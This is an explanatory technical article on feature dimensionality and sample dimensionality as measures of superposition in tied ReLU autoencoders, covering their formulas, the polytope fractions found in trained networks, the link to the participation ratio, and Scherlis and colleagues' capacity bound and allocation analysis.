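# Feature dimensionality and sample dimensionality as measures of superposition, in autoencoders and beyond

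## What the two measures count

Feature dimensionality is a score between 0 and 1 for how far one feature of a neural network's input has a dimension of the network's hidden space to itself, rather than sharing it with other features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for very small networks whose features were known in advance because the researchers had generated the data. A few months later, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to individual training examples, which gives sample dimensionality. Both measures are used to study superposition, the representation of features along overlapping directions.

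### Features, directions and interference

A hidden layer with m neurons turns each input into m numbers, the coordinates of that input's hidden vector in an m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a direction in the hidden space. The more of the property an input has, the further its hidden vector extends in that direction. Deciding which properties count as features is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, then any property that humans can understand, but they worked with properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. The difficulty does not arise in their toy networks, where the features are the entries of the input.

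Suppose feature i has the value x_i and the direction vector W_i. The hidden vector is then the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … + x_nW_n. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction, which measures how far the hidden vector extends along that direction. If all the directions are at right angles to one another, the reading contains only that feature. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the reading of one feature also includes part of the features it overlaps with, an effect called interference.

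Superposition can be worth the interference for two reasons. First, an m-dimensional space has room for only m exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with m. Second, many features are sparse (zero on most inputs), so two overlapping features are seldom active together.

The network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this is the tied ReLU autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. This one takes n numbers x, compresses them into m numbers, and reconstructs them:

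h = Wx,  x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is an m × n weight matrix whose i-th column is the direction vector W_i, b is a learned bias vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is "tied" because it uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct, so W_i is unambiguously the direction for feature i. Each input entry is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

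Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of what the ReLU adds. Two features are each on with probability p and otherwise off, and the hidden space has one dimension. The first feature pushes the single hidden number up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1. A positive number then signals the first feature and a negative number the second, and a ReLU on each side separates them. Reconstruction fails only when both features are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². The total expected error is 2p², compared with p for a network that keeps one feature and reads the other as always off, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. The best decoder without a nonlinearity recovers only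 half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### One score per feature

In their first experiments Elhage and colleagues looked at two numbers for each feature. The length ‖W_i‖ showed whether the network represented the feature at all, and the summed squared projections of the other features onto its direction showed whether it shared that direction. Feature dimensionality combines them:

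D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's vector, so it grows with the strength of the representation. In the denominator, Ŵ_i is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as W_i, and Ŵ_i · W_j is the projection of feature j onto that direction. The denominator sums the squares of these projections over all n features, including feature i itself, which contributes ‖W_i‖². D_i is therefore feature i's share of the total squared length along its direction. If no other feature has a component along that direction, D_i is 1. In the one-dimensional example above, where two features point in opposite directions, D_i is 1/2 for each.

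Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1 in a plane. Each has zero projection onto the other, and both score 1. If we add a third vector c, also of length 1, halfway between them at 45° to each, its projection onto either one has length cos 45° = 1/√2, which squares to 1/2.

| Vector | Own squared length | Squared shadows of the other two | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 + 1/2 | 1 / (3/2) = 2/3 |
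| b | 1 | 0 + 1/2 | 1 / (3/2) = 2/3 |
| c | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1 / 2 = 1/2 |

The third vector scores lowest because it overlaps with both a and b, which are still orthogonal to each other. The scores add up to 11/6, slightly less than 2, the number of dimensions in the plane and the most they can add up to.

A feature's score depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angles between them. If c grows to length 2 and keeps its direction, its squared length rises to 4 and its score rises to 4/5. Its squared projection onto a and onto b rises from 1/2 to 2, so the scores of a and b fall to 1/3. A strongly represented feature thus takes a larger share of the directions it overlaps. Multiplying all the vectors by the same nonzero number leaves every score unchanged.

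Shi and colleagues point out that D_i is algebraically identical to the "feature capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues defined in 2022. They add that it describes only the geometry of the weights, and does not by itself show how accurately a decoder can recover a feature or whether later computation uses it. One reason is that squaring the overlaps in the denominator removes their signs, so a neighbour at 60° and a neighbour at 120° lower the score equally. The sign matters for the autoencoder. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU sets the unwanted negative reading to zero, whereas a positive overlap leaves an error unless the offset b cancels it.

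Trained autoencoders turn out to favour a handful of particular fractions, which correspond to regular geometric figures.

### One score per training example

Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on limited datasets, where a network may memorise individual examples. To see how the examples sat in the hidden space, they replaced the feature vectors in the formula with hidden vectors. If X_i is the i-th of T training examples and h_i = WX_i is its hidden vector, the sample dimensionality of that example is

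D(X_i) = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

with the sum now running over the T training examples. A score of 1 means that no other example in the training set has any component along this example's direction. (Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, print the two definitions side by side and credit both to Elhage and colleagues, but the version for examples is from the later paper.)

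The two measures are equal in the special case where the training set consists of exactly one example per feature, with that feature at 1 and all others at 0, because h_i then equals W_i. Real examples mix several features, so the measures can differ. For example, a network may spread its examples out evenly while its feature directions are arranged irregularly, or the reverse.

A sample score also depends on the other examples in the training set. If an example that scores 1 is duplicated, both copies score 1/2, although the network has not changed. The number of examples can also affect the score. If T hidden vectors of equal length form a regular polygon in a plane, their squared projections onto any one of them add up to T/2 times its squared length, so each example scores 2/T. Ten examples arranged this way score 0.2 each, and a hundred score 0.02 each, although both sets form regular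 polygons. Sample scores from training sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable without adjustment.

### From single scores to a whole set

A score for every feature or example makes a long list, and researchers often want one number for the entire representation. A common choice is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces back to Bell and Dean in 1970. It takes a list of non-negative values λ and returns

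PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D of the values are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank, which is the number of nonzero values. Adding one tiny value raises the rank by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio.

For a set of vectors, the values λ are usually the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix M, the table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product W_i · W_j. The eigenvalues give the squared length that the whole set has along each of its principal axes. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, write feature dimensionality in terms of the same table:

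D_i = (M_ii)² / (M²)_ii

Multiplying the top and bottom of the original formula by ‖W_i‖² gives this result, because M_ii is the squared length of W_i and (M²)_ii is the sum of the squared inner products of W_i with every vector in the set.

The connection to the participation ratio now takes three steps. Suppose that all n vectors have the same length ℓ, so that every M_ii equals ℓ². Then

1/D_i = (M²)_ii / ℓ⁴

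Add this up over all i. The diagonal entries of a matrix sum to its trace, written tr, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues, and so

Σ_i 1/D_i = tr(M²) / ℓ⁴ = Σλ² / ℓ⁴

The sum of the eigenvalues of M itself is nℓ². Putting both into the participation ratio gives

PR = n²ℓ⁴ / Σλ² = n² / Σ_i (1/D_i) = n × [n / Σ_i (1/D_i)]

The expression in square brackets is the harmonic mean of the scores D_i, so for vectors of equal length the participation ratio is n times that mean. In the example with a, b and c, the reciprocals of the scores are 3/2, 3/2 and 2, which add up to 5, and the participation ratio is 9/5 = 1.8. The eigenvalues of that Gram matrix are 2, 1 and 0, which give the same value, (2 + 1 + 0)²/(2² + 1² + 0²) = 9/5.

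The participation ratio describes a whole set of vectors and doesn't determine the D_i of each member. Take three other unit vectors in the plane, two of them identical and the third at right angles to both. Their D_i values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Like a, b and c, they have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, and so a participation ratio of 1.8. But the third vector has a dimension to itself, which is not true of a, b or c.

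Ivanov and colleagues show that D_i depends on how a vector is divided among the principal axes, which the eigenvalues alone do not determine. D_i equals the vector's squared length divided by a weighted average of the eigenvalues, where each weight is the share of that squared length lying along the corresponding axis. The vector c lies wholly along the axis with eigenvalue 2, so its score is 1/2. The vectors a and b are split equally between that axis and the axis with eigenvalue 1, so their average is 3/2 and their score is 2/3.

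Vector length and centering both matter when comparing published figures. If the vectors differ in length, each 1/D_i enters the participation ratio with a weight of ‖W_i‖⁴, so short vectors hardly count. The identity holds for uncentered vectors, but Chun and colleagues note that researchers in neuroscience and machine learning commonly subtract the average activation first. This can change the result considerably when the hidden vectors all lean in one direction.

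### Mixed neurons without shared dimensions

Superposition began as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Chan (2024) wrote *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* to distinguish the two after noticing that many researchers and grantmakers treated them as the same.

Rotating all the feature vectors together can change how many features each neuron responds to, but it doesn't change the features' dimensionality. If two features lie along the neuron axes of a plane, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both vectors by 45° moves them to (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2), and each neuron then responds to both features. The inner product of the two vectors is still zero (−1/2 + 1/2 = 0), so they remain at right angles and both features still score 1. Rotating the space back recovers the original arrangement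 without loss. The formula for D_i contains only inner products, which rotation preserves. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions.

Mixed neurons can also arise in other ways. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers, and its neurons responded to both numbers even though four neurons are enough to represent two inputs separately. Researchers disagree about how common mixed neurons are in large models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the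 Researcher*. Neither position establishes the model's feature dimensionalities, because computing them requires the directions of the features, which researchers have to estimate in a trained language model.

### Low scores and short vectors

A dimensionality near 1 means that a feature has a dimension dedicated to it, but a dimensionality near 0 can mean two things. According to Göring and colleagues, either the network has not learned the feature or the feature shares its space with others.

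Both cases can produce the same score. If fifty features of length 1 point in the same direction, the network represents each at full strength, and each scores 1/50 = 0.02. A feature whose vector has length 0.1 and lies at 45° to a single feature of length 1 also scores about 0.02, because its numerator is 0.01 and its denominator is 0.01 + 0.5. The network has barely learned this second kind of feature, and its one neighbour contributes almost all of the denominator.

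A feature can score 1, as if it had a dimension to itself, even when the network makes almost no use of that dimension. For example, a vector of length 0.001 at right angles to all the others scores 1 because its numerator and denominator are both 0.000001. The participation ratio gives such a vector almost no weight. If this vector and two orthogonal unit vectors make up a set in three dimensions, each scores 1, but the participation ratio of the set is barely above 2.

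The remedy is to report the squared length ‖W_i‖² next to D_i, or ‖h_i‖² next to the score of an example. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used this check in an experiment with tied ReLU autoencoders, and in one case it changed the conclusion. With 160 features, 20 hidden dimensions and each input entry zero 99% of the time, every feature scored about 0.08, and Bal's procedure marked features below 0.1 as possibly missing. But the squared lengths averaged 1.40, more than the 1 of a cleanly represented feature with a dimension to itself. The network had represented all 160 features, each overlapping slightly with many others.

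Bal's printed formula projects onto W_i, while the original projects onto the unit vector Ŵ_i, so Bal's figures must be converted before they can be compared with others. Restoring the unit vector multiplies each score by the squared length of W_i, which turns 0.08 into roughly 0.11. It also changes the result of Bal's own example of a tiny vector with a perfect score. That vector, (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), lies at 45° to two unit vectors, just as c did, and its score under the original definition is practically 0.

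## An autoencoder with 400 features and 30 dimensions

Elhage and colleagues devised feature dimensionality to understand an unexpected graph. They had trained a series of tied ReLU autoencoders with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, varying only the sparsity S, the probability that an input entry is zero. All 400 features were independent, equally sparse and equally important. The number of features hardly affects the result as long as it is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, and doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features that the network learns.

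### Two plateaus in the average

Elhage's team counted the learned features by adding up all the squared weights, which gives ‖W‖²_F. A learned feature has a vector of squared length close to 1, so it adds about 1 to the total, while a dropped feature adds about 0. Dividing the number of hidden dimensions, m, by this count gives the dimensions per feature, m / ‖W‖²_F.

As the features became sparser, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly as the network packed in more features. With 30 dimensions, these plateaus correspond to 30 and 60 features. At the second plateau, the weights contained antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions.

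An average of 1/2 can also arise without such pairs. Thirty dimensions could hold 60 features if ten of them had a dimension each and the other fifty shared the remaining twenty dimensions as ten pentagons. No feature would then have half a dimension. To measure how much of a dimension each feature had, Elhage and colleagues defined a score for individual features, D_i.

Dimensions per feature plateau at 1 when the inputs are dense, meaning that few entries are zero, but the individual scores do not cluster there. On such inputs, a network that behaves like a linear one does best by keeping a 30-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input, and because the features are identical, every such subspace is equally good. The Gram matrix M is then a projection, so M² = M, and D_i = (M_ii)² / (M²)_ii reduces to M_ii, the squared length of the feature's vector. These squared lengths add up to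 30, so the 400 features score 30/400 = 0.075 on average, even though the dimensions per feature equal 1.

### The fractions and their shapes

Plotted for every feature at every level of sparsity, the scores clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. Each nonzero fraction belongs to a regular arrangement of vectors, and the angles between the vectors determine it. If all the vectors have length 1, the projection of one onto another is the cosine of the angle between them, and so

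D_i = 1 / (sum of the squared cosines between vector i and every vector, itself included)

In a regular pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant vectors at 144°. The cosine of 72° is 0.309, which squares to 0.095, and the cosine of 144° is −0.809, which squares to 0.655. The squared cosines, including 1 for the vector itself, sum to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so the score is 1/2.5 = 2/5. The same calculation gives the other fractions. A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, with one turned by 45° relative to the other.

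| Arrangement | Vectors | Dimensions | Cosines with the other vectors | Sum of squares, including itself | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 (twice), −0.809 (twice) | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 1/3 (twice), −1/3, 0.138 (twice), −0.805 (twice) | 8/3 | 3/8 |

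In every row, the score equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors, because each arrangement spreads its squared length evenly over all directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls such an arrangement a tight frame. If k vectors of length 1 spread evenly over d dimensions, their squared lengths along each direction add up to k/d, so each vector scores d/k. (An antiprism has this property only at one particular height, and a taller or flatter one scores slightly below 3/8.) According to Shi and colleagues, even spreading also gives the smallest total squared overlap possible for unit vectors. For five vectors in a plane the minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it because each of its vectors contributes 1.5.

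Different shapes can have the same fraction, however. The eight corners of a cube also spread evenly over three dimensions and also score 3/8. Ivanov and colleagues note that even spreading determines the shape only for simplices, which have one more vector than dimensions, such as the antipodal pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. Elhage's team therefore drew a graph for several of the networks, connecting features whose vectors were not orthogonal, and identified the shapes from the graphs.

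The fractions also appeared during training. In a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, some features' scores jumped from one value to another and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, although one drop was very small.

### Shapes in separate subspaces

Five points can spread out on a sphere as a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If five features shared three dimensions evenly, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues found features at 2/3 and 1/2, but no cluster at 3/5.

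The polar vectors are at right angles to the equatorial ones, so neither group adds to the other's denominators. An equatorial vector overlaps only with the other two corners of its triangle, so its denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 + 0 = 3/2. A polar vector overlaps only with its opposite, so its denominator is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2. The triangle uses two dimensions and the pair uses one. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with two games of chance. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, "heads" and "tails" lie in opposite directions along the remaining axis, and the features of one game never interfere with those of the other.

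A pentagonal bipyramid divides in the same way into five features with dimensionality 2/5 and two with 1/2, whereas each would have 3/7 if all seven shared the three dimensions equally. An octahedron consists of three antipodal pairs at right angles, so its six features each have dimensionality 1/2 whether it is counted as one shape or three. Geometers call a shape built from others in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product. This construction may explain why one-, two- and three-dimensional shapes appeared in a 30-dimensional space, since a large arrangement can consist of many small ones at right angles.

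Small groups also limit interference. If each of the 400 features is active 1% of the time, an average of four are active on each input. But dropped features don't interfere with others because their vectors have almost zero length, and only its partner can interfere with a feature in an antipodal pair.

### Why these shapes form

Two quantities compete in the loss. Suppose that exactly one feature is active, with the value 1, and that all features are equally important. Summed over the possible choices of the active feature, the reconstruction error is

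Σ_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

The first sum measures the network's error in reproducing the active feature, and it shrinks when the network represents more features. Elhage and colleagues call this reduction the feature benefit. The second sum measures the interference with all the other features. A linear network has a similar loss but without the ReLUs, so every overlap, positive or negative, increases the loss, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers the total.

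The pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron contain only negative overlaps, so the ReLU removes the interference when a single feature is active. Shi and colleagues work through the triangle. If one feature is active with the value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, t, 0 and 0. If two features are active with the value 1, their readings are both 1/2. If all three are active with equal values, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

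The error added by sharing dimensions therefore depends on how often features are active together. In the earlier example of two on-off features in one dimension, sharing gave the lower error whenever each feature was active less than half the time. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives formulas for adding a feature opposite an existing one. For input values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the experiment with 400 features, those formulas put the limit on how often each feature can be active at 4/7.

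The plateau at 1/2 may also be long for a geometric reason. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m nonzero vectors with no two at an acute angle, and it holds 2m only when they form m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another. With 30 dimensions, the network can therefore represent up to 60 features without false readings when only one feature is active. With more than 60, some overlaps must be positive, as they are in the pentagon and the antiprism, which both lie below 1/2.

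A network can cancel small positive overlaps with a negative offset b, but the offset also lowers the active feature's output, so the vectors must be longer to compensate. For a pentagon and an input of exactly 1, complete cancellation requires an offset of −0.447 and a squared length of 1.447. The active feature's output is then 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and a neighbour's is 0.309 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0. But if the active feature has the value 0.2, the sum is 0.289 − 0.447, which is negative, so the ReLU sets the output to 0. Training has to balance the loss of small values against interference between features.

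The longer vectors leave each feature's score at 2/5 but would lower the average dimensions per feature from 2/5 to 2/(5 × 1.447) = 0.28, because the sum of squared weights would be more than seven for five features. This sum therefore overstates the number of features once the network relies on negative offsets.

If a fixed number of vectors have length 1, the rest have length 0 and the offsets are zero, the feature benefit is constant and only the interference can vary. Reducing it means spreading points over a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons would arrange themselves on a sphere, and several of the observed shapes are solutions to it. However, electrons repel one another at every distance, while the repulsion in the autoencoder stops once two vectors are 90° apart.

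### When the features are unequal

To see how differences between features affect the shapes, Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was active 5% of the time, the vectors formed a regular pentagon. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proves that regular polygons are critical points of the loss for this kind of network, where a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the loss.

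They then varied how often one of the five features was active. The other four vectors moved away from it when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. These changes were gradual until the feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others. At that point, two antipodal pairs at right angles replaced the pentagon, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero. A regular pentagon has five features that each score 2/5, while the new arrangement has four that score 1/2 and one that scores 0. Both sets of scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

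The jump occurs where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. On either side of the crossing, training can still get stuck in the worse arrangement, because gradient descent rarely moves a network from one to the other. Elhage's team therefore trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. The scores of a single trained network may reflect its random starting weights as well as its data.

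Correlations between features also change the shapes. Features that tended to be active together took orthogonal directions when there was room and lay side by side when there was not. Features that were never active together took opposite directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that a ReLU autoencoder trained on correlated features arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six or more. As the number of hidden dimensions approached the number of inputs, the autoencoder approached one dimension per feature.

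When there is too little room even to place their vectors side by side, two correlated features can merge, and the network keeps only their sum. Both vectors then point in the same direction with length 1/√2, and each feature has a feature dimensionality of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. Features in an antipodal pair have the same dimensionality, but merging loses the information about which feature is active, which an antipodal pair preserves. The squared lengths of the vectors distinguish the two arrangements, because they are about 1 in an antipodal pair and about 1/2 in a merged one. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported that two uncorrelated features can also merge in one dimension when both are important and not very sparse.

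### A link to the network's errors

Elhage and colleagues changed the inputs by at most a tenth of the average input's length, choosing the changes that would harm the reconstruction most. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and the vulnerability closely followed ‖W‖²_F / m, the number of features per dimension.

Overlapping directions are a plausible cause of the vulnerability, because they let a change in one input entry alter the reading of another. But the experiment varied sparsity, which affected both curves, so their match does not prove that the overlaps caused the vulnerability. In a brief test of the reverse direction, training the networks on altered inputs reduced superposition, which gives the explanation some support. Removing superposition completely took alterations as large as 80% of the input's length.

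### Whether the shapes are peculiar to the toy model

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the geometry. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because others reproduced the results. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI produced similar plots of the individual scores and their jumps during training, and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that Redwood had reproduced the plot of the average.

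Later work also suggests that the shapes depend on the setting. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic loss can form one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU autoencoder forms several small shapes. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with vectors of almost zero length and one with vectors of substantial length. But Guo and colleagues treated the overlaps between represented features as random noise when predicting the loss. They associate regular shapes with networks that have few dimensions and few active features. If r features overlap in this way and spread evenly over m dimensions, each has a dimensionality of about m/r, which can change gradually with the width, so clusters at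 particular fractions are not a general sign of superposition.

### What made the scores readable

Four properties of the autoencoder made its scores easy to interpret. First, the features were known, so there was no need to estimate which directions to score or how many.

The autoencoder's weights were tied, so it was clear which vector to score for each feature. Elhage and colleagues also trained a different network to compute absolute values, with separate input and output weights and a ReLU in its hidden layer. They found it harder to study how individual features were embedded in this network, so they examined the weights of each neuron instead.

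The model also had only one hidden layer, with no nonlinearity inside it. Its parameters affect the output only through the offsets and the table WᵀW, which contains the same inner products that determine D_i. Ivanov and colleagues mainly credit this property for the clean results of their own analysis of the model. In a deeper network, each layer has its own representation, and the loss also depends on how later layers use it.

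The features far outnumbered the dimensions, so the network had to drop some features or let them overlap. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who both worked on the original experiment, later found that cleaner shapes often emerged with more features for the same number of dimensions, especially at high sparsity, and with longer training. An autoencoder with at least as many dimensions as features can give every feature its own dimension, so a lack of dimensions would not explain a score below 1.

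## How much dimension there is to share

In the regular shapes that Elhage and colleagues identified, the scores add up to the number of dimensions the shape occupies, but the scores of the vectors a, b and c added up to less. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that the total never exceeds the rank of W, the number of dimensions the feature vectors span. They used this limit to explain why a network gives some features a whole dimension, others a fraction of one and the rest none.

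They called their score feature capacity and defined it as

C_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

with C_i = 0 for a vector of length zero. Dividing the top and bottom by ‖W_i‖² turns it into feature dimensionality:

C_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)² = D_i

### The limit and its proof

The shortest proof compares D_i with the leverage score ℓ_i, which is the squared length of vector i after the space is rescaled. The rescaling stretches or shrinks the space along each principal axis on which the vectors have nonzero components, until the squares of all the vectors' components along that axis sum to 1.

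Let λ_1, …, λ_r be the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, where r is the rank of W, and let p_ia be the share of ‖W_i‖² that lies along axis a. In this notation, the earlier expression for D_i in terms of the eigenvalues is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_a p_ia λ_a

The rescaling divides squared lengths along axis a by λ_a, and so

ℓ_i = ‖W_i‖² Σ_a (p_ia / λ_a)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ_a p_ia λ_a) × (Σ_a p_ia / λ_a) ≥ (Σ_a p_ia)² = 1

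which means that D_i ≤ ℓ_i. After the rescaling, the set has a squared length of 1 along each of r axes, so the leverage scores add up to r. Therefore

Σ_i D_i ≤ Σ_i ℓ_i = r ≤ m

The vector c lies along a single axis, so its leverage score equals its dimensionality, 1/2. The vectors a and b are split equally between the axes with eigenvalues 2 and 1, so each has a leverage score of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, but a dimensionality of 2/3. The leverage scores add up to 2. The dimensionalities add up to 1/6 less, because those of a and b are each 1/12 lower than their leverage scores.

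The gap can be much larger. Two unit vectors 1° apart span a plane, so their leverage scores are both 1, but their dimensionalities are barely above 1/2 and add up to about 1. If the angle shrinks to 0, the leverage scores drop abruptly to 1/2, while the dimensionalities hardly change. Scherlis and colleagues considered the leverage score as an alternative definition of capacity and noted that it can jump in this way. They left open which definition would be more useful in realistic models.

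### When the total reaches the limit

D_i equals ℓ_i only if all the axes along which W_i extends have the same eigenvalue. The total reaches the rank only if this holds for every nonzero vector. The vectors then fall into groups in orthogonal subspaces, and each group's squared length is spread evenly over its subspace. Scherlis and colleagues call these groups blocks and proved that every W whose total reaches the rank has this form.

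A regular pentagon of unit vectors is a single block. Its total squared length of 5 spreads evenly over two dimensions, so both eigenvalues are 5/2. Each vector has a leverage score of 1/(5/2) = 2/5, which is also its dimensionality, and the five scores add up to 2.

Doubling the squared length of one of the five vectors raises the eigenvalue along its direction to 7/2. The spread is no longer even, and the other four vectors now have components along two axes with different eigenvalues. The total falls only to about 1.98, so a total close to the limit is weaker evidence of even spreading than it may seem.

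The vectors in a block may differ in length. If the block's common eigenvalue is λ, then D_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ, so each vector's score is proportional to its squared length. Scherlis and colleagues also proved that any list of scores between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is achievable with some W. How the features divide the fixed total must therefore depend on the training loss.

### How the loss divides the dimensions

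If giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, the best network uses all m dimensions, and the remaining problem is how to divide them among the features, which resembles allocation problems in economics. The marginal benefit of capacity for a feature is the decrease in the loss per unit of additional capacity. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. So at the optimum, all features with a fraction of a dimension have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this common level when its capacity is 1, and nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even when its capacity is 0.

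To calculate an allocation, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that computes a function and doesn't reconstruct its input. The inputs x_i are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is a single number, Σ_i v_i x_i², in which v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of the m hidden neurons squares its input, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant, ‖Wx‖² + b. With the best b, the expected squared error is

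(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

Here k is the kurtosis of the inputs, the average of x_i⁴. It is high when an input is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum measures the error in the network's coefficients for the squares x_i², and the second penalises products x_i x_j that appear in the output but not in the target.

The second sum is a sum of squared overlaps, as is the denominator of C_i, so the loss depends on W only through the lengths and capacities of the features. Once each vector has the best length for its capacity, the marginal benefit is

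2 × ( (k − 1) v_i / ((k − 3) C_i + 2) )²

The kurtosis k determines whether features share dimensions because C_i is multiplied by k − 3 in this expression. When k is above 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian variable, the marginal benefit of capacity falls as a feature receives more of it, and features can share dimensions. When k is below 3, the marginal benefit rises, so the best allocation gives one dimension to each of the m most important features. When k is exactly 3, the marginal benefit is constant, and if all features are equally important, every allocation that uses all the dimensions is equally good.

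Sparse inputs have high kurtosis. If an input is nonzero with probability p and then uniform over an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. The table applies the formula to four features in two dimensions.

| Importance | Capacity if active 20% of the time (k = 9) | Capacity if active 90% of the time (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
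| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the sparse case, the two middle features each have a marginal benefit of 5.12. The most important feature is still at 18 with a whole dimension, and the least important starts at only 1.28. Sharing gives an expected loss of 3.52, compared with 8.32 for a network that drops one of the middle features. In the dense case, the best shared arrangement has a loss of 1.37 and dropping the feature has a loss of 1.04. (The two middle features are interchangeable, so either one can be dropped.)

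The threshold of 3 is specific to this loss and to independent inputs. To test how far the pattern generalizes, Scherlis and colleagues trained versions of their network and of the autoencoder with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations (GELU is a smoothed ReLU). In their own network, all three activations gave similar results. As one feature became more important, its capacity jumped from 0 to 1 when the inputs were dense and rose gradually when they were sparse.

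In the autoencoder, the capacity stayed near 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs, over a broad region. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The quadratic network gives a feature a whole dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the other five, however sparse they are.

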